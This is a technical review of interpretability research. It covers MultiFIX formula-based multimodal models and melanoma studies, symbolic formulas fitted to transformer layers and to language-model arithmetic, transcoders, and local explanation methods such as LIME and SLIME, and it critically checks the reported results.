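Besides end-to-end training, they tried pretraining parts of the model, using either an autoencoder for the images or "single-input" networks, which predict the final answer from one kind of data. In the "hybrid" strategies, all three networks then trained together. In the "sequential" ones, the pretrained parts stayed frozen while the rest trained, though one version unfroze the image network after 15 passes through the data. The table gives the average balanced accuracy over five splits of the data, before any replacement.

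| Strategy | AND | XOR | Multiclass | Multifeature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.485 | 0.655 |
| Tabular data only | 0.693 | 0.552 | 0.453 | 0.674 |
| End-to-end | 0.939 | 0.899 | 0.823 | 0.798 |
| Hybrid, autoencoder | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.799 |
| Hybrid, single-input | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.798 |
| Sequential, autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.812 | 0.691 | 0.703 |
| Sequential, autoencoder, later unfrozen | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.849 | 0.766 |
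| Sequential, single-input | 0.901 | 0.766 | 0.742 | 0.743 |

Of the six strategies, those that kept part of the model frozen throughout had the lowest averages on every problem. Most differences between strategies were not statistically significant, but with only five splits, the tests could easily miss a real difference. Malafaia and colleagues suggest choosing a strategy to fit the task. Pretraining makes sense, for example, if a hospital has many more images than complete patient records.

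End-to-end training scored 0.899 on XOR here, compared with 0.495 in 2024. The tabular rule was simpler, with two relevant variables out of 10 instead of three out of 15. The tabular network also had an extra layer, and the model could use up to three features of each kind. The paper does not test which of these changes helped, but the result shows that end-to-end training can learn some XOR problems.

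For each problem, Malafaia and colleagues then took one trained model and replaced its tabular and fusion networks.

| Problem | Before replacement | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| XOR | 0.940 | 0.975 |
| Multiclass | 0.920 | 0.995 |
| Multifeature | 0.864 | 0.884 |

On XOR, the evolved fusion formula had its own thresholds, 0.3 for the tabular feature and 0.7 for the image feature. It predicted "yes" if both features were above their thresholds or both were below, which is equivalent to XOR because the tabular feature was inverted. An image feature of 0.6 counted as a "no", whereas the fixed threshold used in 2024 would have made it a "yes".

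The gains on three of the four problems are encouraging, but they also mean that the formulas did not exactly reproduce the networks they replaced. On the multiclass problem, balanced accuracy rose by 0.075, so the original model and the version with formulas must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of cases, averaged over the classes.

The artificial problems also suited formulas because their true rules were short and used only comparisons and simple logic, which were among the available operators. A compact formula could therefore be closer to the true rule than the network was and remove some of the network's errors, but a disease may not follow such a short rule.

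### Finding faults by reading the formulas

One advantage of the formulas is that they can show which cases a model gets wrong. In 2024, Malafaia and colleagues tested a problem in which the answer was "yes" if two conditions were both true:

1. The picture had a circle, and the tabular property A was present.
2. The picture had a rectangle, or the tabular property B was present.

The trained network had a balanced accuracy of only 0.789, and the fusion formula's was similar. The formula contained counterparts of the two conditions but checked whether they were equal, whereas the actual rule requires both to be true. Two false conditions are also equal, so the model wrongly predicted "yes" when neither was met. In the second condition, the formula also used a sum instead of OR. If both parts are true, the sum is 2 instead of 1, and the comparison with the first condition fails.

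A reader can use this to work out which combinations of features lead to mistakes, while the accuracy score measures only how common mistakes are. Malafaia and colleagues blame the neural training for both faults. Their explanation is plausible, but the original network may have made different mistakes. Running that network on the suspect cases would help test the explanation.

The tabular formula for property A was harder to judge. It was equivalent to

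x₀ + x₁·(x₅ + x₇) + x₂ < 1.4

while the true rule was x₀ + x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The direction is reversed because the feature is inverted. The sum x₅ + x₇ has nothing to do with A, but it averages 1, so the formula behaves like a noisy version of the true rule. Someone who did not know the true rule might look for a reason why x₅ and x₇ matter.

In the 2025 multifeature problem, Malafaia and colleagues plotted the image network's two features for different pictures and found that each mixed information about the circle and the triangle. Ideally, each feature would have represented a different shape. Low values of I₁ went with a triangle and no circle, values of I₂ above about 0.8 went with neither shape, and I₁ > I₂ indicated a circle. When a circle was present, it was hard to tell from the features whether there was also a triangle.

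The triangle affects the answer in a quarter of the cases with a circle, or one-eighth of all cases. If the model had to guess in these cases, it would get about 6% of all cases wrong, which is roughly half of its total error. The example also shows that a bottleneck limits the number of features but not how much information each one contains. A single number can represent several properties if each combination of properties has its own range of values.

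### Two melanoma studies with different questions

The first medical test used 1,000 cases from the ISIC 2020 Challenge Dataset, a public collection of skin images. The task was to detect melanoma from a close-up image of the lesion, its location, and the patient's age and sex. Malafaia and colleagues found almost no benefit from combining the image with the tabular data.

| Input | Balanced accuracy |
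|---|---|
| Image only | 0.806 |
| Tabular data only | 0.627 |
| Both, best of five versions | 0.812 |

The five versions used one to five features of each kind and scored from 0.787 to 0.812. The best one used two of each. Its lead of 0.006 over the image network is much smaller than its standard deviation of 0.040, and picking the best of five versions favors the combined model.

The fusion formula made the reason clear, because it was essentially I₁. The second image feature was nearly a duplicate of the first, and the model did not use the tabular features at all. Even a tabular formula that expressed a sensible rule about age would have had no effect on the diagnosis. A doctor who saw only the inputs and the score could easily have assumed that the model took age into account.

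In 2025, Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues, in *Learning Multimodal Explainable AI Models from Medical Images and Tabular Data*, reported that combining the inputs clearly outperformed using either one alone. They again used 1,000 cases from the ISIC collection, but they changed the task. The new "melanoma risk" had four classes:

class = 2·melanoma + (age > 60)

They did this because the original task depended too little on the tabular data. The new label is defined so that predicting it requires both inputs. A model that has every patient's age but cannot recognize melanoma can get only two of the four classes right, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and the tabular network scored 0.500.

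The image network scored 0.541 on the four classes. The same kind of network scored 0.794 on the original melanoma label, so without any information about age, the image network should have scored only about 0.40. The images therefore seem to contain some information about the patient's age, perhaps because skin changes over time.

The combined model averaged 0.763 with end-to-end training, 0.746 with hybrid training and 0.656 with sequential training. A model that used the exact age and detected melanoma as well as the image network would score about 0.79. The result shows that MultiFIX can discover two separate features without labels for either. The experiment did not test whether a patient's age improves melanoma detection, but the 2024 study did and found no clear improvement.

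The best single model, from hybrid training, scored 0.838 before the replacement and 0.837 after it. Its tabular formula was T = 1 if age < 63, which is the inverse of the true feature with a slightly different threshold. Malafaia and colleagues suggest that the training data may have had no patients between 60 and 63, in which case both thresholds would split the patients the same way.

The paper gives the fusion formula as 2I + T − 1, but this does not match the classes:

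| Patient | Correct class | I | T | 2I + T − 1 | 2I − T + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No melanoma, younger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No melanoma, older | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Melanoma, younger | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Melanoma, older | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The printed formula is wrong for every older patient, so it could not have scored 0.837. The version in the last column classifies patients correctly and agrees with the paper's truth table, so the signs are probably misprinted. Readers can find this error with a four-line table, which they couldn't do with the weights of a fusion network.

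### Readable formulas with unreadable inputs

The main objection to MultiFIX is that the image features remain a black box. In the 2024 melanoma model, the fusion formula amounts to a single variable, which is the output of a deep network. The formula, though simple, therefore does not explain how the model recognizes melanoma.

Heat maps help only a little, because they show where the network found something important but not what it found. If the edge of a lesion lights up, the network may have responded to an irregular border, a change in color, or a hair lying there. Malafaia and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM limits the meaning one can attach to an image feature, and would prefer image networks that are interpretable by design.

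The heat maps also depend on which layer Grad-CAM is applied to. Both melanoma studies used an early part of the network, while the comparison of training strategies used the last part, as guidelines recommend. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures. In the 2024 XOR test, the heat maps highlighted straight lines in rectangles and curves in circles. The network may well have used these lines and curves to distinguish the shapes, but an early layer would tend to highlight edges even if it hadn't.

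Researchers can find out what a feature means in artificial pictures by comparing it with the shapes they drew. Something similar may be possible with medical images if dermatologists label properties such as asymmetry or color in a sample of them. This could reveal mixed features like those in the multifeature problem, but only for the labeled properties.

The formulas are still useful because they show whether the model uses the tabular data, how it combines them with the image, and where thresholds such as the age limit lie. Doctors could correct the age limit without retraining the image network. The formulas are less useful when more of the decision comes from the image. They completely explain the part about age in the four-class risk, but for plain melanoma detection they show almost nothing except that the decision comes from the image.

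More recent work uses MultiFIX for cancer survival analysis, where the same objection applies to features from scans. *Automated and Interpretable Survival Analysis from Multimodal Data* (Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) combines computed tomography with clinical variables. A follow-up, *Towards interpretable models for multimodal survival analysis* (Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the abstract book of ESTRO, the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology.

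### Evolving the features when training fails

The XOR of three properties remained unsolved, and Malafaia and colleagues suggested that evolutionary methods might succeed where backpropagation fails. Britton tested this idea in *Evolving MultiFIX* (2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. He evolved the features' values on individual training cases, rather than formulas for the features, and then trained the networks to reproduce those values.

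The main problem was the XOR of a circle in the image, x₁ > x₂, and x₃ > x₄. Britton allowed one image feature and one tabular feature, so the tabular feature had to be the XOR of the two comparisons. He used 400 of the 800 training cases for the search. Each candidate solution was a list of 800 zeros and ones, with one guess for the image feature and one for the tabular feature in each of the 400 cases.

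To score a candidate, the program goes through four steps:

1. It trains the image and tabular networks to output the guessed values.
2. It trains the fusion network to predict the correct answers from the guessed values.
3. It puts the three networks together and trains them end to end on all 800 cases.
4. It uses the final training error as the candidate's score.

GOMEA, the general algorithm from which GP-GOMEA derives, then changes the guesses and keeps a change if the error does not rise. Scoring one candidate takes only about 2.7 seconds, mainly because the pretrained image encoder stays frozen and the program can store its outputs. But with 36 candidates of 800 values each, trying one change per value takes 28,800 training runs per generation. Each search ran for two weeks, and the main one completed 14 generations.

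Ordinary MultiFIX training had a balanced accuracy of 0.617 on this problem. When Britton supplied the true feature values for the 400 cases, accuracy rose to 0.783 on average, which shows that the networks can represent a much better solution than ordinary training finds. All four evolutionary runs, each with a different random seed, produced candidates that beat ordinary training on test data, and the best candidate came close to the result with the true values. Picking the best candidates by their test scores makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, where a user would have to choose without those scores.

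The evolved values matched the true features only loosely, and without the final end-to-end training the models did little better than guessing. A few of the initial random candidates already came close to the ordinary result, and most of the improvement came in the first few generations. Britton also found that closer agreement with the true features did not always lead to better predictions. He therefore recommends improving how the networks learn from the guessed values instead of strengthening the evolutionary search.

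The models also tended to be very confident when wrong, which would be a serious problem in medicine. Britton tested only the neural version, with no formulas in it. Short formulas may not reproduce the learned features well if those features match the true ones only loosely.

On the simpler AND and XOR problems, the evolved values did not improve on ordinary training, which already worked well. Britton advises trying ordinary training first and using the two-week search only if that fails.

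## Formulas fitted to transformers

The fusion formulas in MultiFIX needed only a few inputs because Malafaia and colleagues had built a bottleneck into the network. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have no such bottleneck. Researchers can either compress thousands of numbers before fitting a formula to a single layer, or treat the whole model as one function from question to answer. They have tried both, mostly on small models.

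### The feed-forward layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It processes these lists in a series of blocks, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list. In GPT-2, an early language model, the feed-forward layer computes

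MLP(x) = W₂·σ(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂

where x has d numbers, W₁ expands them to 4d, σ is a nonlinear function, and W₂ brings the result back to d numbers. According to Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, these layers hold roughly two-thirds of each block's weights.

Tan and colleagues experimented on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024 with 28 blocks. Each feed-forward layer expands 1,536 numbers to 8,960 and reduces them back to 1,536, using about 41 million weights. Replacing a layer directly would require 1,536 formulas, one per output, each with 1,536 variables to choose from. For a nine-node formula, going from three variables to 1,536 multiplies the number of candidates by about eight trillion. Such a formula could also use at most five inputs, while every output of the layer depends on all 1,536.

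### Replacing layers in Qwen2.5

Tan and colleagues therefore compressed the layer's inputs and outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. Each component is a weighted sum of all 1,536 numbers. They tested various combinations on three layers and kept 32 components of the input and eight of the output. PySR then searched for one formula per output component, using 6,000 recorded samples and SymTorch's usual operators (addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials). In the hybrid model, the program calculates the 32 input components, evaluates the eight formulas, and expands the results back to 1,536 numbers.

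To measure the damage, they used perplexity, the standard score for predicting text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always divided its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. The original model scored 10.79 on test text from Wikipedia.

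Tan and colleagues first replaced each of the 28 layers on its own and ranked them by how much this raised perplexity. They then replaced up to ten together, starting with the layers that raised it least. They also ran two controls. One compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but kept the original layer in between, and the other skipped the layer. The table gives the increase in perplexity for each version.

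| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Layers skipped | Speed gain with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

Speed here means throughput, in tokens processed per second. Replacing four layers also reduced memory use by 10.7% and kept the increase in perplexity within three points, which Tan and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable loss.

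The damage grows much faster than the number of replaced layers. For the ten least harmful layers, the damage from replacing each one alone adds up to 4.9 points on the validation text, but replacing all ten together does 19.7 points of damage on the test text. Tan and colleagues fitted each layer's formulas separately, on inputs from the intact model, so errors build up from one replaced layer to the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes between testing replacements on intact and distorted inputs, and notes that a perfect replacement would score about the same on both.

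### What the formulas add to compression

Tan and colleagues write that the formulas clearly beat the compression-only control, but also that the two perform nearly the same at most points. Their detailed results support each claim over part of the range. With up to three layers, the two versions differ by at most 0.03 points. From four layers on, the formulas do better, and the gap widens quickly.

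The wide gap between the formulas and the control is weak evidence that the formulas imitate the layer well, because from seven layers on the control does worse than skipping the layers altogether. This is probably because the control gives the original layer inputs rebuilt from only 32 components, which are unlike anything it was trained on, whereas the search fitted the formulas to those same components.

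Skipping is the more informative comparison. With one layer replaced, the formulas avoid about a fifth of the damage that skipping causes, and with four layers about a third, so most of what these layers contribute is lost. Even these fractions may overstate the formulas' benefit, because Tan and colleagues describe skipping as replacing the layer with the identity function. Taken literally, that would add the layer's input to the token's list a second time, which could do more harm than adding nothing.

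Tan and colleagues conclude that compression, not the formulas, is the main source of error. This fits most layers but not the second, where compression alone raised the perplexity by 4.8 points and the formulas raised it by 1,982. The cause may be a reciprocal or an exponential that returned enormous values for some inputs, but they do not investigate it.

The experiment also lacks a simple control, a linear map from the 32 input components to the eight output components. Balogh's results suggest that such a map might do well. He replaced whole feed-forward layers with a single matrix, fitted by least squares and without compression. This raised perplexity by only 1.6% to 2.5% for layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, and by less than 4% for layers 7 to 15 of Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model. In Qwen2.5, formulas raised perplexity by 4.1% at the best single layer. The models differ, so these percentages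 are only roughly comparable, but without a linear control it is unclear whether the evolved formulas needed their nonlinear terms.

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive the best-fitting polynomial for a feed-forward layer directly from its weights, without an evolutionary search. Their quadratic formulas explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of the networks they studied.

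The alternative to speeding up a model this way is to use a smaller one. Tan and colleagues' measurements put the hybrids with one to four replaced layers on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, although they claim this for up to seven. With five replaced layers, the hybrid has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (14.21) but processes fewer tokens per second (5,302 versus 6,048). With six or seven, it is slower than the Llama model and has a higher perplexity. These comparisons are approximate because the models tokenize text differently. Retraining the rest of the network after the swap might recover some of the loss, as it did for the Lorenz system, but Tan and colleagues leave that for later work.

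The formulas explain very little about the language model. Each variable is a mixture of 1,536 numbers that usually have no clear meaning themselves, and the compression selects mixtures that vary a lot, whether or not they matter for predicting the next word. To interpret a term such as x₃·x₇, a reader would first have to find out what the two variables respond to, for example by collecting the passages in which each is highest, and those passages may have no common theme. Even a reader who succeeded would understand only the part of the layer's computation that the formulas preserve.

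### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

The variables are easy to understand when the formula describes a whole model's answers to simple questions. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add or multiply two three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a six-digit binary string. A script extracted the final number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula that computes it from the numbers in the question.

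The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR's score favored a different one each time. The multiplication formula, which came up earlier as an example of PySR's scoring, was

x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin x₀))

The formula's extra term looks more like an accident of the search than the systematic error Tan and colleagues take it to be. At x₀ = 132 the denominator is almost zero, and with the printed constants the term is about −660, so the formula would give roughly −264,000 for 132 × 500 instead of 66,000. The same thing happens at 223, 842 and 933. A term like this can fit a few wrong answers at scattered numbers, or go unnoticed if the data don't include those numbers. Showing that the model really has trouble with these numbers would require testing it on them further.

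The search settings also limited which errors a formula could describe. Tan and colleagues allowed only a single variable or constant inside a sine, so sin x₀ was possible but sin(0.63·x₀) was not. Every sine of a variable therefore repeated every 6.28. A single sine could not have matched errors that depend on the last digit of a number, because those would repeat every 10.

The other three formulas cannot be correct as printed, or at least cannot describe a model that mostly answers correctly:

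- **Addition:** the formula multiplies the two numbers, probably because a plus sign is missing. It also contains an unspecified small constant, so nobody can calculate a sum with it.
- **Temperature:** at 30 °C, the formula gives about 32 °F instead of 86. A term close to 1.8·x₀ seems to be missing.
- **Counting:** the formula leaves out the last two digits, and for 000000 it gives −4.8.

Tan and colleagues suggest that counting may be harder because transformers with limited numerical precision cannot, in general, count exactly in arbitrarily long inputs. But that limit does not explain mistakes on strings of six 0s and 1s, since there are only 64 of them.

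Even a perfect formula would describe only a model's answers, not how the model calculates them. The formula x₀ + x₁ fits every answer from any model that adds correctly. Studies of the internal calculations have found much less familiar methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating these points. They checked this by changing the internal values and observing the effect on the answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about hours, days and months. The model first adds in base 10, then converts the sum to the right cycle, such as 12 for months. The study traced part of this mechanism to 28 neurons.

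Researchers still disagree about how general the mechanisms inside language models are. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes one group that thinks the models use real algorithms and another that thinks they use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules. Formulas fitted only to inputs and outputs cannot settle this, because both kinds of mechanism can produce the same answers.

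### Five force laws from one orbit model

A formula can also mislead when it fits a model's predictions poorly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether the transformer had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force is proportional to m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

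They trained the model further to predict the strength of the force, then used PySR to express its predictions in terms of m₁, m₂ and r. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different laws:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
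| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas uses all three variables, and three of them ignore the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, or "galaxy". But each sample is 1,000 points drawn at random from the same test set, and one fixed model made all the predictions, so the differences between the formulas come from the search. No short formula in these variables stood out as a good description, so PySR fitted chance features of each sample.

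The experiment does show that the model's force predictions were far from Newton's law. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar known cases. Using the same settings, PySR recovered Newton's law from those predictions on all five samples. The search could therefore find the law when the predictions came close to it.

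What the transformer computed instead is still unknown. Its predictions depend on a long sequence of positions, and a function of that sequence may be impossible to express well using only m₁, m₂ and r. A fidelity score for each formula would help readers judge this, but the list of recovered laws doesn't include any. The formula fitted to a second transformer, trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, was m₁·e^(−r), which is also wrong but does decrease with distance.

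*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model did not learn Newton's law because it lacked the accurate positions needed to calculate distance. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins are neighbors. In the published model, the best weighted sum of the numbers representing a token recovered its coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86.

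Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers directly on the coordinates and varied how many past positions they received. With two positions, a weighted sum of the model's internal values gave the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the internal values gave the size and shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The long-context model also predicted orbits more accurately. It could do so by fitting an ellipse and following it, as Kepler did, without calculating any forces.

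This makes the orbit results easier to understand, since accurate predictions do not require the law a researcher has in mind. It also resembles the result for the graph networks, whose design determined whether there was a force law to recover. However, Liu and colleagues' test is limited because a weighted sum can show that a network contains a quantity without proving that the network uses it.

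### Transcoders

Most researchers who want to interpret feed-forward layers replace them with transcoders rather than formulas. A transcoder is a network with one very wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce the feed-forward layer's output while keeping nearly all of its hidden units at zero for any one token. Researchers label each unit, or feature, by examining the texts that activate it. The output is a simple weighted sum of the active features, but the number of features makes a transcoder hard to interpret, since there can be more than 260,000 for a single layer. SymTorch's formulas have few variables, but those variables have no labels.

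A replacement that closely imitates a layer's output does not necessarily preserve the model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a much simpler method, which keeps only the most active neurons of the original layer and corrects their output with a fitted linear map. The simpler method reproduced the layer's output less accurately, but kept the model's next-token predictions closer to the original. Some of what the transcoders had learned to imitate evidently did not affect those predictions. SymTorch's compression could have the same problem, because it keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that most affect the predictions.

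Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most models they tested, these copies account for about half or more of all feature activity. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next, so retraining the transcoder could give a somewhat different explanation of the same layer.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the explanations stay the same when the wording changes. For a transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym. In the worst cases they found, about 15 of the 20 stayed the same on average across the layers. When they replaced all the content words before the target word, about 10 did.

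For a given sentence, they then defined a region around the layer's inputs for versions of the sentence with synonyms swapped in, and used a verification program to prove an upper limit on the error anywhere in that region. On GPT-2, the gap between the layers and their replacements was substantial throughout and grew in later layers. Special training reduced the proven limit by about 90% for one sparse autoencoder, a related network that reconstructs the token's list instead of a layer's output. Even so, the program could guarantee only two or three of its 20 strongest features. Some changes in the features may be correct, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21% of single-synonym swaps.

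Nobody seems to have run such a test on evolved formulas. Tan and colleagues report average perplexity on ordinary text, which can hide rare but very large errors. Interval arithmetic, which Keijzer used to reject unsafe divisions, could at least bound a formula's output. Proving that the formula stays close to the original layer would be harder because that layer has 41 million weights.

### Transformers designed for formulas

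*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids compression by changing the transformer itself. In its Discrete Transformer, each token carries a list of separate variables. An attention head can only copy one number from one position, and each small feed-forward network reads two variables and returns one. The choice of variables starts as a mixture and gradually becomes definite during training. PySR then has to find formulas with only two inputs, and a program assembles them into Python code.

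One task was to compute the XOR of two neighboring bits. PySR's formula for the only feed-forward network involved was

v = 3.57·(x₁ − 0.41)·(x₀ − 0.41) − 0.61

where x₀ is the current bit and x₁ the previous one. The model's output was −0.56·v plus small multiples of the two bits. Multiplied out and rounded, this is x₀ + x₁ − 2·x₀·x₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

The extracted programs were right on every test case for 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, their accuracy ranged from 0.02 to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues selected tasks whose rules PySR's operators can express, so the success rate would probably be lower on an unrestricted set of tasks.

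They also showed that the design affects which algorithm the model learns. On a task about a spring, the model usually found the rule yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When they hid the two previous outputs, it found yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so the two are equivalent. The program shows which rule the model used because its formulas come from the parts of the model that do the calculating. A formula fitted to an ordinary transformer's answers could not show this.

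Zhang and colleagues' models are small and each learns a single task, so the method cannot be applied to an existing language model. Tan and colleagues used language models from 2024 with only one to two billion parameters, while Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders on models with up to 27 billion. No one appears to have published a test of evolved formulas on the feed-forward layers of a larger or more recent language model. Larger models usually have wider layers, so 32 input components would probably capture even less of what those layers do.

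## Formulas that explain a network without replacing it

A formula can describe a neural network without running inside it, as Tan and colleagues' formulas for Llama's arithmetic did. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence by Genetic Programming* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2022), genetic programming can make machine learning easier to understand either by producing this kind of explanation or by evolving readable models from the start. An explanatory formula may be local, describing the network's behavior near one input, or global, covering all inputs.

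### Lines and curves near one case

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, explains a single prediction with a linear model. It generates many artificial cases, gets the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those outputs. Mei (2021), in *Towards Better Explainable AI Through Genetic Programming*, writes the quantity to minimize as

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the network, g is the linear model and z is an artificial case. Ω(g) limits complexity, for example the number of inputs. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original case grows.

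SHAP, another common method, gives each input an importance score. The score is the average change in the output when that input is added, over every possible order of adding the inputs. Take the function x₁·x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. The first input to change has no effect and the second adds 1, so each scores 0.5. The function (x₁ + x₂)/2 gives the same scores although its inputs do not interact, a difference that a formula shows.

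GPX evolves a formula where LIME fits a line. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, does the same but also uses real data. It looks for the formula s that minimizes

Σ π(zᵢ)·(f(zᵢ) − s(zᵢ))² + M·Σ (f(zⱼ) − s(zⱼ))²

The first sum covers artificial points, sampled from a normal distribution around the case. The second covers the J most similar real cases, and M sets their weight. Sampled points can combine inputs in impossible ways, such as a two-year-old with a long smoking history. Including real cases keeps the formula tied to combinations that occur.

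Suppose a network estimates risk from body temperature as f(x) = x², where x is the difference from 37 °C. The patient's temperature is normal, so x = 0. With σ² = 2 and M = 1, three sampled points and two real neighbors give:

| x | Point | Weight | Network | Best line | Formula x·x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | real | 1 | 4 | 2.19 | 4 |
| −1 | sampled | 0.61 | 1 | 2.19 | 1 |
| 0 | sampled | 1 | 0 | 2.19 | 0 |
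| 1 | sampled | 0.61 | 1 | 2.19 | 1 |
| 2 | real | 1 | 4 | 2.19 | 4 |

The best line is flat because the rises on the two sides cancel out. Its loss is 13.1, and a doctor reading it would conclude that temperature does not matter. The formula has three nodes and a loss of zero. For a patient at 40 °C, however, a line works well. Within a tenth of a degree of that temperature, the line 9 + 6·(x − 3) is off by at most 0.01.

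The balance between SLIME's two sums depends on the number of inputs, d. If σ² is the variance of the sampled points along each input, their average weight is 3^(−d/2). With eight inputs this is about 0.012, so 500 sampled points count about as much as six real neighbors. The SymTorch tutorial *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* gives defaults of ten neighbors and no sampled points. A formula with several constants could easily fit ten points without matching the network between them.

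### Tests against LIME

Ferreira and colleagues tested GPX on ten regression and ten classification datasets. On each dataset they trained a random forest (which combines many decision trees), a deep neural network, and a support vector machine (which separates classes with as wide a margin as possible). They explained 100 test predictions from each model, 6,000 in all. Every explainer used the same 1,000 artificial points around each case.

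| Explainer | Mean squared error (regression) | Agreement with the model (classification) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 7.577 | 65.8% |
| Decision tree | 0.083 | 85.2% |
| GPX | 0.065 | 89.9% |

GPX's lead over decision trees was statistically significant only for classification. LIME's errors had a standard deviation of 36.9, so a few very bad fits probably account for much of its average error. Ferreira and colleagues also scored the explainers on the same points used to fit them, which favors flexible models over linear ones.

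Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight datasets, with one small neural network and five cases for each. For the six classification datasets, they measured the KL divergence between the surrogate's class probabilities and the network's at the case itself, which is 0 for a perfect match. They also drew 500 new points near each case and measured the weighted share on which the surrogate and the network chose the same class. These are the averages over the five cases:

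| Dataset | Inputs | KL, LIME | KL, SLIME | Agreement, LIME | Agreement, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 70% | 100% |
| Pima Diabetes | 8 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 33% | 99% |
| Wine | 13 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.03 | 0.00 | 62% | 100% |
| German Credit | 61 | 1.32 | 0.00 | 81% | 81% |
| Adult (income) | 108 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 67% | 85% |

SLIME had a lower average weighted squared error than LIME on both regression datasets, with 0.07 against 1.67 on concrete strength and 0.37 against 14.5 on California house prices, in standardized units.

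These gaps are weak evidence that curves fit better than lines. LIME's weighted R² was negative in nine of the ten regression cases and fell as low as −74. A line fitted to the neighborhood used for scoring could hardly do that badly, since a flat line at the local average scores 0. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its library's default settings, which spread the artificial points over the whole range of the training data, so LIME fitted a much larger region than the one they scored it on. A fairer test would fit a line to the same points as SLIME.

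SLIME's near-perfect KL values may also make it look better than it is. The row numbers of the test cases suggest that these cases came from the training data. If so, each case was its own nearest neighbor, so SLIME was tested on a point it had already fitted.

SLIME's R² was negative in four of the ten regression cases, so a constant would have described the network better. In one Adult case, LIME matched the network perfectly while SLIME had a KL divergence of 0.68. Some of the formulas are also hard to read, such as one that combines ten inputs to explain a single German Credit decision.

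### Misreading a local formula

Ferreira and colleagues explain one prediction of a random forest for diabetes with the formula

−67.934·S₆ + BMI + 158.525

where S₆ is a blood measurement and BMI is body mass index. They conclude that a lower BMI is relevant to slowing the disease in this patient. But the scikit-learn version of the data rescales every input, and BMI runs only from about −0.09 to 0.17. Going from the highest BMI to the lowest changes the result by 0.26 points, on a scale that runs from 25 to 346. The formula in fact implies that BMI hardly matters to the forest near this patient. Even a large coefficient would describe the forest, not the disease.

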